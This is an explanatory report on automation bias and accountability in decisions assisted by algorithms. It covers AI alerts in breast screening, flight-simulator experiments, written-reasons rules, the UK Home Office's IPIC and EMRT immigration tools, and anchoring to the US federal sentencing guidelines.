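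The experts switched to the AI system's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assisted estimates. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. These 38 cases account for the 7% automation bias rate that the researchers report.

Anchoring can shift an estimate a long way without moving it across the threshold. The researchers fitted a formula in which the final estimate was roughly 0.55 times the expert's earlier estimate plus 0.44 times the AI estimate. Suppose the true figure is 50% and the AI estimate is 10%. Without the formula's constant term, an expert who first estimated 30% would end up at about 21% and cross the threshold. An expert who first estimated 60% would fall much further, to about 37%, but would still count as correct, so the automation bias rate would include only the first expert.

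The experts had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. They switched from right to wrong 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But with the countdown, they gave the AI estimate more weight (0.48 rather than 0.41), and their average error after a wrong switch was 28 percentage points rather than 19. There were too few of these switches to put much faith in the exact figures.

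The AI system still made the experts more accurate overall, and it also helped under time pressure. The experts gave more weight to the AI estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own earlier estimate (0.74) than when it was further away (0.30).

These weights may exaggerate the AI system's influence, because no group estimated the same images twice without help. An expert whose first estimate was poor would probably do better on a second attempt, and so would move towards a good AI estimate even without seeing it. Some of the 38 harmful switches could also be ordinary inconsistency. The unaided estimates came two weeks before the assisted ones, so the experiment does not test what happens when someone records a judgment and then immediately sees the advice.

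Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone is biased. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI system relied on it more. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports a related pattern among trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. They changed their ratings for mixed reasons, including noticing something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI system.

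### What courts and welfare offices could borrow

A court or welfare office could withhold an alert until the official has recorded a decision, as PRAIM's software does in breast screening. The office could then easily verify the first judgment and see how often an alert changed it. Officials would also see the score only when it conflicted with their decision. In the experiments modelled on RisCanvi, by contrast, people saw an assessment in every case, and judging first did little to improve their final answers.

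PRAIM's low alert rate would be harder to copy in court. Its radiologists saw an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations. In 20.7% of the cases that the Dane County judge decided without the PSA, the judge chose a signature bond although the tool recommended cash bail. If an alert followed each of those decisions, the judge might soon dismiss alerts the way radiologists dismissed the early software's marks. A higher threshold for alerts would reduce their number but leave more of the judge's possible mistakes unchallenged.

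PRAIM's alert appears only after a radiologist reads the scan as normal, so it can lead to more recalls but cannot prevent an unnecessary one. That is easier to defend in screening, where a recall means another scan, than in court, where the equivalent is jail. Alerts shown only after lenient decisions would push judges towards detention, whether or not the alerts were right, so a court would also need to show alerts after harsh decisions.

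Child welfare hotlines are a closer match, because opening an investigation is more like recalling a woman for tests. Allegheny County could show a high-risk warning only after a screener has recorded a decision to close a report. Its software now preselects investigation for high-risk cases. The late warning would keep the first judgment independent, but it would still depend on the score being right. It would also have failed to appear during the fault that hid most of the county's flags.

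Two features of breast screening have no real equivalent for judges and call screeners. One is routine double reading, in which a second radiologist reads the same images and a conference can stop a needless recall if one of them is mistaken. Most judges and call screeners decide alone, and an appeal or a supervisor's review may be delayed or never happen. Without that second check, a wrong late alert would probably do more damage.

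In breast screening, it also usually becomes clear later whether radiologists were right, both when they recall a woman and when they don't. A recalled woman has tests, and a cancer that radiologists missed will often appear within a few years. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use this follow-up to learn whether radiologists were right to reject 1,156 alerts. A court has no such follow-up for the defendants it jails, so even if it counted how often judges switched to detention because of an alert, it would not know how many of those changes were mistakes.

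## Accountability experiments: what having to justify a decision does

PRAIM's software showed radiologists a conflicting assessment only after they had committed to a reading. A duty to give reasons can apply even when an official has already seen the score. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for having to justify a decision to someone else. Some of the earliest experiments on whether accountability reduces automation bias took place in flight simulators.

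### The flight-simulator experiments

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how automated aids affect pilots and coined the term "automation bias". *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

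The aid followed a script and used no risk score or machine learning. Of 100 events, it gave correct instructions for 88, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so checking them would have exposed every mistake.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
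| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The first row shows errors of omission. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students who had to watch for everything themselves. The second row shows errors of commission, with an over-reliance rate of 65%. Only one student rejected all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one.

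Even so, the aid improved the students' overall performance by five correct responses in 100. They followed it even though they underrated it. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. An accurate notice about its reliability, like the warnings that Wisconsin's courts attach to COMPAS, would have raised their opinion of it.

### Imposed and felt accountability

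Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But in a later analysis of the same data, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable.

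*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 NASA abstract, reports the same pattern for students and commercial pilots. The pilots were probably the same group, so this is not separate confirmation. The finding is also only a correlation. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, and a new rule would not make other people conscientious.

In a later experiment with more encouraging results, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do simulated flight tasks and made some of them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not accountable. One possible reason for the difference between the two studies is that professional pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Judges might resemble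 the pilots in this respect, while newly hired call screeners might be more like the students.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017) describes a smaller test, in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountability may have led students to catch more of the worse aid's mistakes, or to reject more of the better aid's correct advice.

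In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites the 2000 experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but doubts that such findings necessarily apply to current systems. Flight simulators also differ from risk scores because a student who checked the gauge knew at once whether the aid was wrong, whereas a judge can read the whole file and still not know whether a defendant will come to court.

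### When accountability improves thinking

In a review written with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Lerner (2003) sets out conditions under which accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical. Lerner and Tetlock highlight when people learn that they are accountable, whether they know what their audience thinks, and whether they must answer for their reasoning or for the result.

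Timing matters because people who know in advance that they will have to justify a decision can look for weaknesses in their own view and change it, while those who learn afterwards already have a position to defend. Under a permanent rule requiring written reasons, officials know about the requirement before they open the file, but they may still write the reasons after making up their minds.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the effects of whom people had to justify their views to and when they wrote down their thoughts. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. Others knew from the start that they would have to justify their views to another participant, whom the researchers described as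 liberal or conservative, or did not describe. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before choosing a position, and half did so afterwards.

Trained raters gave each person's writing a complexity score from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of the death penalty scored 1, and someone who weighed the horror of some crimes against the danger of executing an innocent person scored 3. The researchers also measured how liberal each person's stated position was, again from 1 to 7.

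| Audience | Complexity, wrote first | Complexity, chose first | Liberalism, wrote first | Liberalism, chose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Accountability clearly produced more complex thinking only among people who wrote before choosing a position and did not know their audience's views. Their complexity scores still averaged only 2.05, so most were some way short of weighing two considerations. Among people who had already chosen a position, accountability made the writing simpler because they were building a case for their choice.

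If officials behave the same way, reasons written after a decision will tend to leave out the evidence against it. Officials who have accepted or rejected a high score will list the facts that support their choice, and that list would not help them notice a mistake.

The experiment is indirect evidence about risk scores because it involved no algorithm. Opinions on the death penalty also can't be marked right or wrong, so more complex thinking was not necessarily more accurate. But Tetlock and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who expected to justify their views paid more attention to all the evidence and were less attached to their first impressions. Expecting to justify a decision could therefore reduce the influence of a score that an official sees at the start.

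### An audience that favours the score

People who wrote first also moved towards their audience's views when they knew what those views were. Compared with the anonymous group, they were 0.69 points more liberal when they expected to face a liberal and 0.43 points more conservative when they expected to face a conservative. Those who chose a position first showed no significant shift. Conformity seems to have required time to think, although the researchers had expected it to be automatic. While preparing for the conversation, people apparently worked out how the other person saw the issue and adopted part of that view.

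This is a problem for the idea that officials should simply write their reasons before deciding. If a caseworker can see the risk score and knows that a supervisor trusts it, writing first gives the caseworker time to become persuaded by the supervisor's likely arguments. The caseworker may then write a thoughtful note that supports a wrong score.

Real officials often know what their audience prefers. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, one judge reported being asked to defer to the tool, although its supporters say judges are free not to follow its recommendations. The researchers warn that such an instruction could create automation bias even if judges don't consider it binding. Experienced staff can also conform to their audience's preferences. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting of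 real advertising agency employees in which accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information that was acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information.

Writing reasons before seeing the score should reduce this problem. If a supervisor always sides with the score, the caseworker doesn't know the supervisor's opinion about a particular family until the score appears, so the situation is closer to answering to an audience with unknown views. This protection would be incomplete because a caseworker can often guess that a family with ten earlier reports will score highly. It would also end once the score appeared, and the caseworker could still change the decision to match.

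### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Requiring written reasons mostly makes people answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability), rather than for whether it turned out well (outcome accountability). In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers compare the two for intelligence analysts, who also have to make predictions from incomplete evidence.

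Their case against relying on outcomes applies even more strongly to bail. It is unfair to blame analysts for events they could not control, and acting on a prediction can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. Albright's account of blame in Kentucky implies that a judge who answers only for visible outcomes has reason to detain more people. That makes the judge stricter but no better at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones. Judges under such a system would probably write their reasons to defend themselves against future headlines, and citing the tool's high-risk rating would help them do that.

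People can also manipulate outcome measures. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of division managers at H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year and timed shipments to make sure earnings rose. If an agency graded caseworkers on accuracy, they might prefer easy cases.

Process accountability should encourage officials to look for evidence besides the score, provided the reviewer cares about that evidence. A useful form might follow the US intelligence standards that the chapter reproduces and cover the quality of the sources, the uncertainty of the judgment and plausible alternatives. For a bail decision, the form could require the judge to name an important fact that the score leaves out and the best evidence against the chosen outcome, neither of which a blank box labelled "reasons" requires.

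Paying more attention to the file can also do harm. Tetlock and Mellers cite research in which accountable people were more easily distracted by information that predicted little. A judge who feels obliged to write something specific might give too much weight to an out-of-state address, the kind of weak predictor that seems to have misled some judges into overriding a better algorithm. The same literature links accountability to greater risk aversion, which usually favours detention at a bail hearing.

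### Before the score, in every case or only for overrides

The three ways of requiring reasons should have different effects. An official who must write reasons before seeing the score cannot cite it and has to find other evidence. This also leaves a dated record of the original judgment. The main danger is that the official will defend that judgment too stubbornly when the score is more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues' experiment provides some support for this approach, but it did not test how people respond to advice that arrives after they have written their reasons.

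A two-sided rule that lets officials see the score first makes following the score about as much work as rejecting it, which removes one incentive to agree. But officials can still satisfy the rule by citing the score itself or by repeating facts already counted in it. The judge in Hassan Travis's case did both when he listed the recommendation alongside the charge that had produced it. Requiring at least one reason independent of the score would make this harder.

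A one-sided rule requires an explanation only for overrides, as in New Jersey's detention hearings and the software that British immigration officers use. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decision-makers who treat the recommendation as a reference point and dislike errors made by departing from it more than errors made by following it. They follow the recommendation too often, and their decisions reflect less of the information that only they have. The model does not include written reasons, but a rule that makes departure more laborious would also encourage people to follow the recommendation.

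The consequences depend on which overrides people abandon. Suppose an official disagrees with the score in 20 yes-or-no cases and is right in 12 of them.

| Effect of requiring reasons for overrides | Right overrides kept | Wrong overrides kept | Correct decisions, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Official drops half of all overrides at random | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Official drops mainly weak overrides | 10 | 2 | 16 |

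When an official drops a wrong override, the decision follows the score and is correct. In the last row, having to explain makes the official realise that six of the eight wrong overrides were poorly supported. A one-sided rule could therefore help in a court like those that Angelova and colleagues studied, where most judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. It would do more harm at a hotline like Allegheny County's, where experienced screeners often had good reason to ignore a faulty score. In either place, it would not correct wrong scores that the official never questioned.

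*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* instead proposes withholding the recommendation when the algorithm is least certain. The official would then have no recommendation to treat as a reference point or to override in the cases where private information is probably most valuable.

### Tests with algorithmic advice

Recent research on algorithmic advice has come close to testing the effect of written reasons but has not isolated it. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites work by Li and colleagues in which people predicted diabetes with help from an AI system. Explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. This suggests that structured thinking can help people reject bad advice without losing the benefit of good advice. But reflection is not the same as answering to a reviewer, and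 it is hard to say how much reflection contributed because it was combined with explanations.

In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned an experiment on selective adherence. It would repeat an earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants, this time randomly making some of them accountable before they decided. The abstract gives the design but no results. The question matters for rules that require written reasons, because someone who follows a prediction only for members of a stereotyped group may find it easy to write a respectable explanation each time.

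An experiment registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* began in October 2025 and should end in December 2027. Participants forecast demand for a product from two numbers, some with the help of an AI tool. The researchers separately vary how much participants trust the tool and how accountable participants are for its errors. The experiment should show whether accountability changes reliance on AI advice, but forecasting from two numbers leaves little room for the outside knowledge a caseworker or judge might include in a written explanation.

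None of these experiments compares the three rules. The flight-simulator studies combined accountability with automation but did not vary written reasons, while Tetlock and colleagues varied when people wrote but used no automated advice. A direct test would give officials the same cases and scores, with some scores known to be wrong. It would randomly assign them to write reasons before seeing the score, after seeing it in every case, only when overriding it, or never. Researchers would then report how often each group followed wrong scores and right ones. Until someone runs such a test with real officials, the case for one rule over another rests largely on theory and on experiments that tested other questions.

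### Boilerplate and audits

Critics of written reasons object that officials will write whatever satisfies the form. A caseworker with 30 files to close may paste "considered all relevant factors, including the score" into each one. Tetlock and Mellers report a similar worry that process accountability in general can turn into bureaucratic ritual and divert effort from understanding the case to impressing superiors.

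Longer and more specific reasons can be misleading too. Most files contain facts for and against almost any decision. A defendant might have a steady job but two missed hearings, so a judge could choose release or detention on instinct and then write a plausible paragraph defending it. The judge may sincerely believe that explanation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* cites research suggesting that people tend to underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them.

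Even thin records of judges' reasons can be useful when someone reads many of them together. Suppose a judge releases 40 defendants against the algorithm's recommendation, citing steady employment each time. Each explanation may look reasonable, but an auditor can check whether the defendants really had jobs and how often the same judge detained other employed defendants with similar scores. If the judge released 30 of 50 employed white defendants but only 10 of 50 comparable Black defendants, employment does not fully explain the decisions. Stevenson and Doleac's sentencing research, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, found that race, age, marital status and employment were among the facts that predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

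Records can also show good judgment, as the judge's explanation did in Jonathan Mercedes's case. In the study of 62 judges, researchers used case reports to investigate why some judges had outperformed the algorithm, collecting details such as aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. These were ordinary case records, not explanations written under a new rule, but without them the researchers could have seen only that some judges did better.

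Audits only partly justify requiring written reasons, because they cost money and usually come too late for the person whose case went wrong. An agency that collects thousands of explanations and never reads them adds paperwork but no accountability. The case for audits is also much stronger when officials must explain their decisions whether they follow the score or override it. If they explain only their overrides, an auditor can examine their reasons for rejecting the score but has no explanations for the cases where they followed it, including every case of over-reliance.

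## UK immigration enforcement: reasons required only for rejection

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to help staff choose enforcement cases. IPIC recommends an action for a person, which a caseworker accepts or rejects. The software requires caseworkers to explain a rejection but not an acceptance.

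### What the caseworker gets

IPIC applies what the Home Office calls business rules. Each rule includes cases that meet certain conditions, excludes others, and recommends which immigration action to consider next. A hypothetical rule might find people whose visas have expired, leave out anyone with a pending application, and recommend considering the rest for return to their home country. The description of these rules comes from *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom of information ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and access to official records.

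The Home Office told the ICO that it developed the rules itself and that IPIC is not "trained", does no profiling and is not an automated decision-making tool. The campaign group Privacy International describes IPIC as AI, but by the Home Office's description it uses no machine learning and is closer to a database search that also returns a suggestion. It ranks cases but, unlike the PSA, does not appear to estimate the chance of any future event.

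The rules start with the widest possible pool of records, and managers can then narrow the results to suit their priorities. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, there are ten kinds of filter, including location, and managers can filter by nationality. The caseworker receives the remaining cases in order of priority and chooses "accept" if the recommended action is appropriate or "reject" if it isn't.

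The personal information IPIC uses includes names, dates of birth, nationality, records of detention, health and vulnerability, and data from GPS ankle tags, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. The same article mentions thousands of cases in which Home Office records gave the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. When a record is wrong, the recommendation will be wrong even if IPIC applies its rules correctly, and it will look right to a caseworker who checks it against the same record. In Allegheny County, call screeners could find the correct facts in their own records when the score was faulty.

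Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportations, the conditions of immigration bail, and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC is not used for decisions on visas, removal directions, bail or bail conditions, and only suggests which case a caseworker should deal with next. Both accounts could be true, because a suggestion to look at someone's bail conditions is not a decision to change them. But the Home Office also defines acceptance as a judgment that the action is appropriate, which is more than agreeing to review a case.

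The Home Office argued for keeping parts of the user guides secret because people might use them to make their cases "extremely low priority" and so escape enforcement. If that is right, a person's ranking can determine whether officials act at all. No rule about reasons covers people near the bottom of the list, because no caseworker gets as far as accepting or rejecting anything about them.

### Why accepting is easier

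Privacy International found, in documents that the Home Office disclosed, that caseworkers must explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation, and that they can change a rejection for longer than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with heavy targets and a backlog of cases from rubber-stamping recommendations.

Suppose a caseworker has six hours to deal with 60 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Reading each file takes five minutes, so reading all 60 takes five hours and leaves one hour for writing explanations. If each explanation takes four minutes, the caseworker can explain 15 rejections. A caseworker who spots all 20 mistakes must therefore accept five of them, work late or skim some of the files. Accepting five gives an over-reliance rate of 25%, even though the caseworker has no misplaced trust in the tool.

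These invented figures show how requiring reasons only for rejecting a recommendation can increase over-reliance through workload alone. A reviewer who expects to run out of time might stop looking for mistakes, since finding one means writing another explanation.

Requiring officials to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as rejecting one would remove the difference in effort. But four minutes of writing for each of the 60 recommendations would take 240 minutes and leave only two minutes to read each file. Unless the Home Office also reduced the number of cases, decisions might get worse even though staff explained more of them. Having a second official check a random sample of acceptances, as Allegheny County's supervisors could, would take less staff time.

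The time limits on changing a decision could also favour acceptance. In another invented example, caseworkers can change an acceptance for two days and a rejection for eight. If the decisions they regret are spread evenly by when the regret occurs, over the ten days after each decision, they could reverse 20% of the acceptances they regret and 80% of the rejections. Having more time to correct a mistaken rejection is useful, but it doesn't help a person whom a caseworker has wrongly put forward for enforcement.

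Both differences may have innocent reasons. The Home Office might close acceptances sooner because the case then moves to another system, where staff can still correct it. Explanations of rejections can also help programmers fix the rules. If 200 caseworkers reject the same kind of recommendation because the person has an appeal pending, the programmers know which condition to add. However, they learn only about mistakes that caseworkers already catch. If caseworkers accepted every recommendation from a faulty rule, the rule would produce no explanations and could look like one of the best.

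The effect of making acceptance easier than rejection also depends on what the tool recommends. In Kentucky the recommendation favoured release, so a judge who accepted it usually helped the defendant. IPIC's recommendations include detention, removal and the denial of services, as well as voluntary departure, so accepting them will often harm the person concerned.

### The Home Office's defence

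The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate, and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also says that accepting a recommendation does not make the action happen, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. It gave these assurances to the ICO in 2024, before Privacy International made its formal complaint, and they do not contradict the group's account that rejecting a recommendation takes more steps than accepting one.

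Encouraging caseworkers to reject recommendations is better than pressuring them to accept them, but Wisconsin's warnings suggest that a general instruction may do little. The absence of accept and reject targets would be more reassuring if the Home Office also set no targets for the number of cases completed, because caseworkers who are free to reject any recommendation could still have too little time to explain their rejections. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs" without giving figures.

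The Home Office's best point is the separate entry in the casework system, which gives staff another chance to notice a mistake and means that accepting a recommendation also takes some work. If entering an action took as long as explaining a rejection, the caseworker in the example would save no time by accepting. But the extra step is a check only if somebody looks at the case again, rather than just copying across a list of accepted recommendations.

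The tool is neither trained nor an automated decision-maker, but this matters little for automation bias. The aid in Skitka's flight simulator only followed a script, and students still obeyed most of its wrong instructions. Caseworkers may even find a simple rule more convincing than a prediction, because it seems to apply the department's own policy.

After reading the unredacted documents, the ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC and rejected the requester's argument that the training guide showed a wider use of the tool. This gives the Home Office some support, but the ICO was deciding whether publication would harm immigration control. It did not measure how carefully caseworkers review recommendations or rule on whether the design complies with data protection law.

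Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 18 August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group claims that human review is inadequate and that some decisions may in effect be fully automated, contrary to the UK's data protection rules. It wants the ICO to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with IPIC and a related tool for electronic tags, or at least to make it comply with the law. The ICO was investigating, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

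There appear to be no published figures on how often caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations. The evidence therefore shows that the design makes agreement easier, but not how much the design changes decisions. The number of accepted recommendations that staff later decided not to enter in the casework system would be even more useful than an acceptance rate. If that number were close to zero, the second step would probably be a formality.

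The Home Office checks IPIC once a year by taking a random sample of data from a feature or business rule. This could reveal a badly written rule, but not a caseworker who accepts every recommendation without reading it, unless the sample also covered what staff did with the recommendations and why.

### Ankle tags and the harm score

The Home Office requires some people on immigration bail to wear GPS ankle tags, and reviews every three months whether the tracking is still appropriate. In these reviews, it uses the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), which can recommend that the person keep the ankle tag or move to a "non-fitted device", a tracker that is not attached to the body but requires the person to submit biometric information several times a day. Computer Weekly reports that the Home Office used EMRT in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023.

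EMRT also produces an automated "harm score", which sets the minimum time before someone can give up the ankle tag. A reviewer can disagree with an ordinary recommendation, but once the score has fixed the minimum period, the reviewer may have little to decide until that period ends. Privacy International argues that the score amounts to a fully automated decision.

Privacy International says that reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, which is typically to continue the ankle tag or move to the other device. If that is right, a reviewer who believes that someone should have no tracker at all has no obvious way to record that in the tool. Requiring reasons for acceptance would not fix this problem, because it would not add that option.

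The group also found signs of an unpublished policy that automatically treats any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail. If a technical fault cut off a tag's signal for a weekend, EMRT would count this against the wearer, and a reviewer who saw only "poor compliance" might agree with a recommendation to continue tracking. The reviewer could catch the error by asking why contact was lost, but a wearer who doesn't know about the policy has no reason to send in an explanation.

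In March 2024 the ICO issued an enforcement notice to the Home Office over a pilot that tagged up to 600 migrants, because the Home Office had not sufficiently assessed the risks to their privacy (ICO, 2024). Privacy International now alleges a similar failure with EMRT. It says the Home Office relied on IPIC's data protection assessment on the ground that the two tools work alike, which suggests that EMRT is probably rule-based too. However, EMRT's harm score directly affects how long someone wears a tag, whereas IPIC's output is a suggestion about a case.

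### The visa-sorting tool

An earlier Home Office algorithm sorted visa applications into categories such as "red" and "green". The Home Office agreed to withdraw it in 2020 under threat of litigation, and Privacy International says it discriminated between certain nationalities.

A colour rating can affect decisions through the procedure attached to it as well as through anchoring. If officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application or refuse a green one, it would be easier for them to refuse red applications and grant green ones. Two applicants with identical documents could then be treated differently because their nationalities led to different ratings, even if no officer was prejudiced.

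By the winter of 2022–23 the Home Office was using another tool, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, to route visit visa applications. *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, devotes most of its space to the tool, including a chapter on public bodies' duty to consider equality. Privacy International argues that filtering cases by nationality in IPIC may also be direct discrimination. Requiring explanations does not protect against this, because each recommendation may be sound on its own facts while people of one nationality face enforcement more often because managers selected them more often.

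### Fettering discretion

English public law has an older rule against this kind of deference. Officials must not fetter their discretion by applying a policy without thinking about the individual case. Zerilli and colleagues extend this rule to algorithms, associating fettering with tools that a department builds itself and improper delegation with software from an outside company. Fettering is the more natural objection to IPIC because the Home Office wrote its rules.

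Suppose IPIC recommends considering a woman's return, and her file contains a new letter saying she is a victim of trafficking. A caseworker who reads the letter, finds it unconvincing and accepts the recommendation has exercised discretion, even if that judgment is wrong. If the caseworker accepts the recommendation without opening the file, they have probably fettered their discretion, even if the letter is a forgery and the recommendation is right. The legal rule therefore covers more than automation bias, because an official can break it while following a correct recommendation.

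The Home Office could argue that accepting a recommendation is only a step towards a decision. If another official considers the woman's case properly before ordering her removal, the careless click may have no legal consequence. But if that official treats the acceptance as proof that a colleague has already examined the file, each is relying on the other and nobody has considered the letter.

EMRT's limited choices could restrict officials' discretion more directly than inattention does. If the software offers only two outcomes, an official may be unable to choose a third that the law allows, even after reading every page of the file.

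These arguments are largely untested. Zerilli and colleagues looked at six other countries, including Australia, Canada and the United States, and found that fairness problems caused by automation bias had not been a major concern in any of them. They expect more litigation over public-sector algorithms in the coming years.

The one-sided rule would make such a case hard to prove. IPIC requires officials to explain a decision only when they reject a recommendation, but people are most likely to sue when an official has accepted one against them. They may not know that the tool was involved, since Privacy International says that the Home Office doesn't tell people how IPIC contributes to decisions.

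## US federal sentencing: how appeal standards change adherence to a calculated range

The US federal sentencing guidelines are a rulebook, not an AI risk score. They convert facts about a crime and the defendant's criminal record into a range of months in prison. Federal judges have received this calculated range since 1987, and in that time Congress and the Supreme Court have several times changed how closely appeal courts examine sentences. Researchers can therefore compare sentences before and after each change.

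Appeal courts have mostly examined sentences outside the range, much as IPIC requires caseworkers to explain only their rejections.

### How the range is calculated

*Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) describes how a judge calculates the sentencing range. Each crime has a starting offence level on a scale from 1 to 43, such as 4 for trespass and 32 for kidnapping. The judge adds or subtracts levels for facts such as the use of a gun or the defendant's acceptance of responsibility. Points for earlier sentences place the defendant in one of six criminal history categories. A table with 258 cells gives the range for each combination of final level and category. For the average defendant between 1994 and 2010, the range was 30 to 37 months.

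The criminal history part of the guideline calculation resembles a risk score because past convictions help predict reoffending. But the calculated range also reflects a political judgment about what each crime deserves, so it is closer to a recommendation than a forecast. Researchers can usually tell whether a judge followed the range but not whether the range was wrong, so the evidence measures agreement with the range rather than over-reliance on it.

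### What appeal courts did under each standard

Under *de novo* review, an appeal court decides for itself whether the judge had good grounds for leaving the range. Under abuse-of-discretion review, the court defers to the judge and upholds many sentences it would not have chosen. Under a presumption of reasonableness, the court assumes the sentence is acceptable unless whoever appeals shows otherwise.

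In *Koon v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court told appeal courts to defer to trial judges' decisions to depart from the range. Congress ended this deference in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which introduced *de novo* review of departures and required judges to give specific reasons for them in the written judgment. Goldstein (2004), in *What Feeney Got Right*, defended the stricter review. The act also required more reporting on sentencing and limited the grounds for leniency in sex offence cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PROTECT (Amber Alert) Act and the Sentencing Guidelines*.

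In *United States v. Booker* (January 2005), the Supreme Court held that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The court made the guidelines advisory and replaced *de novo* review with review for "reasonableness". In *Rita v. United States* (June 2007), it allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the guideline range was reasonable.

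*Gall v. United States* (December 2007) concerned a man who had left an ecstasy ring after seven months, finished college and started a business. His sentencing range started at 30 months in prison, but the trial judge gave him probation. An appeal court overturned the sentence because it thought such a large departure needed extraordinary reasons. The Supreme Court disagreed and told appeal courts to review every sentence for abuse of discretion, without presuming that a departure was unreasonable. On the same day, in *Kimbrough v. United States*, it allowed judges to depart from a range if they disagreed with the policy behind it.

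| Period | Legal force of the range | Review of departures | Review of a correctly calculated sentence within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Koon*, from 1996 | Mandatory | Abuse of discretion | None |
| PROTECT Act, from 2003 | Mandatory | *De novo* | None |
| *Booker*, from 2005 | Advisory | Reasonableness | Reasonableness, which several appeal courts presumed |
| *Gall*, from December 2007 | Advisory | Abuse of discretion | Abuse of discretion, with an optional presumption in its favour |

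"None" in the last column means that, before *Booker*, appeal courts had no power to review a sentence within a correctly calculated range (Bibas, Schanzenbach and Tiller, *Policing Politics at Sentencing*, 2009).

### How far sentences moved

*Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing* (Bennett, 2014) reproduces the US Sentencing Commission's figures for each period. The first column of figures below covers below-range sentences that prosecutors had not requested. The last two columns are calculated from the Commission's averages.

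| Period | Sentences below the range | Average reduction in those cases | Reduction spread over all defendants | Average sentence as a share of the average range minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Koon* | 15.4% | 17 months | 2.6 months | 84% |
| PROTECT Act | 5.7% | 17 months | 1.0 month | 90% |
| *Booker* | 12.6% | 20 months | 2.5 months | 86% |
| *Gall*, to September 2011 | 17.4% | 21 months | 3.7 months | 83% |

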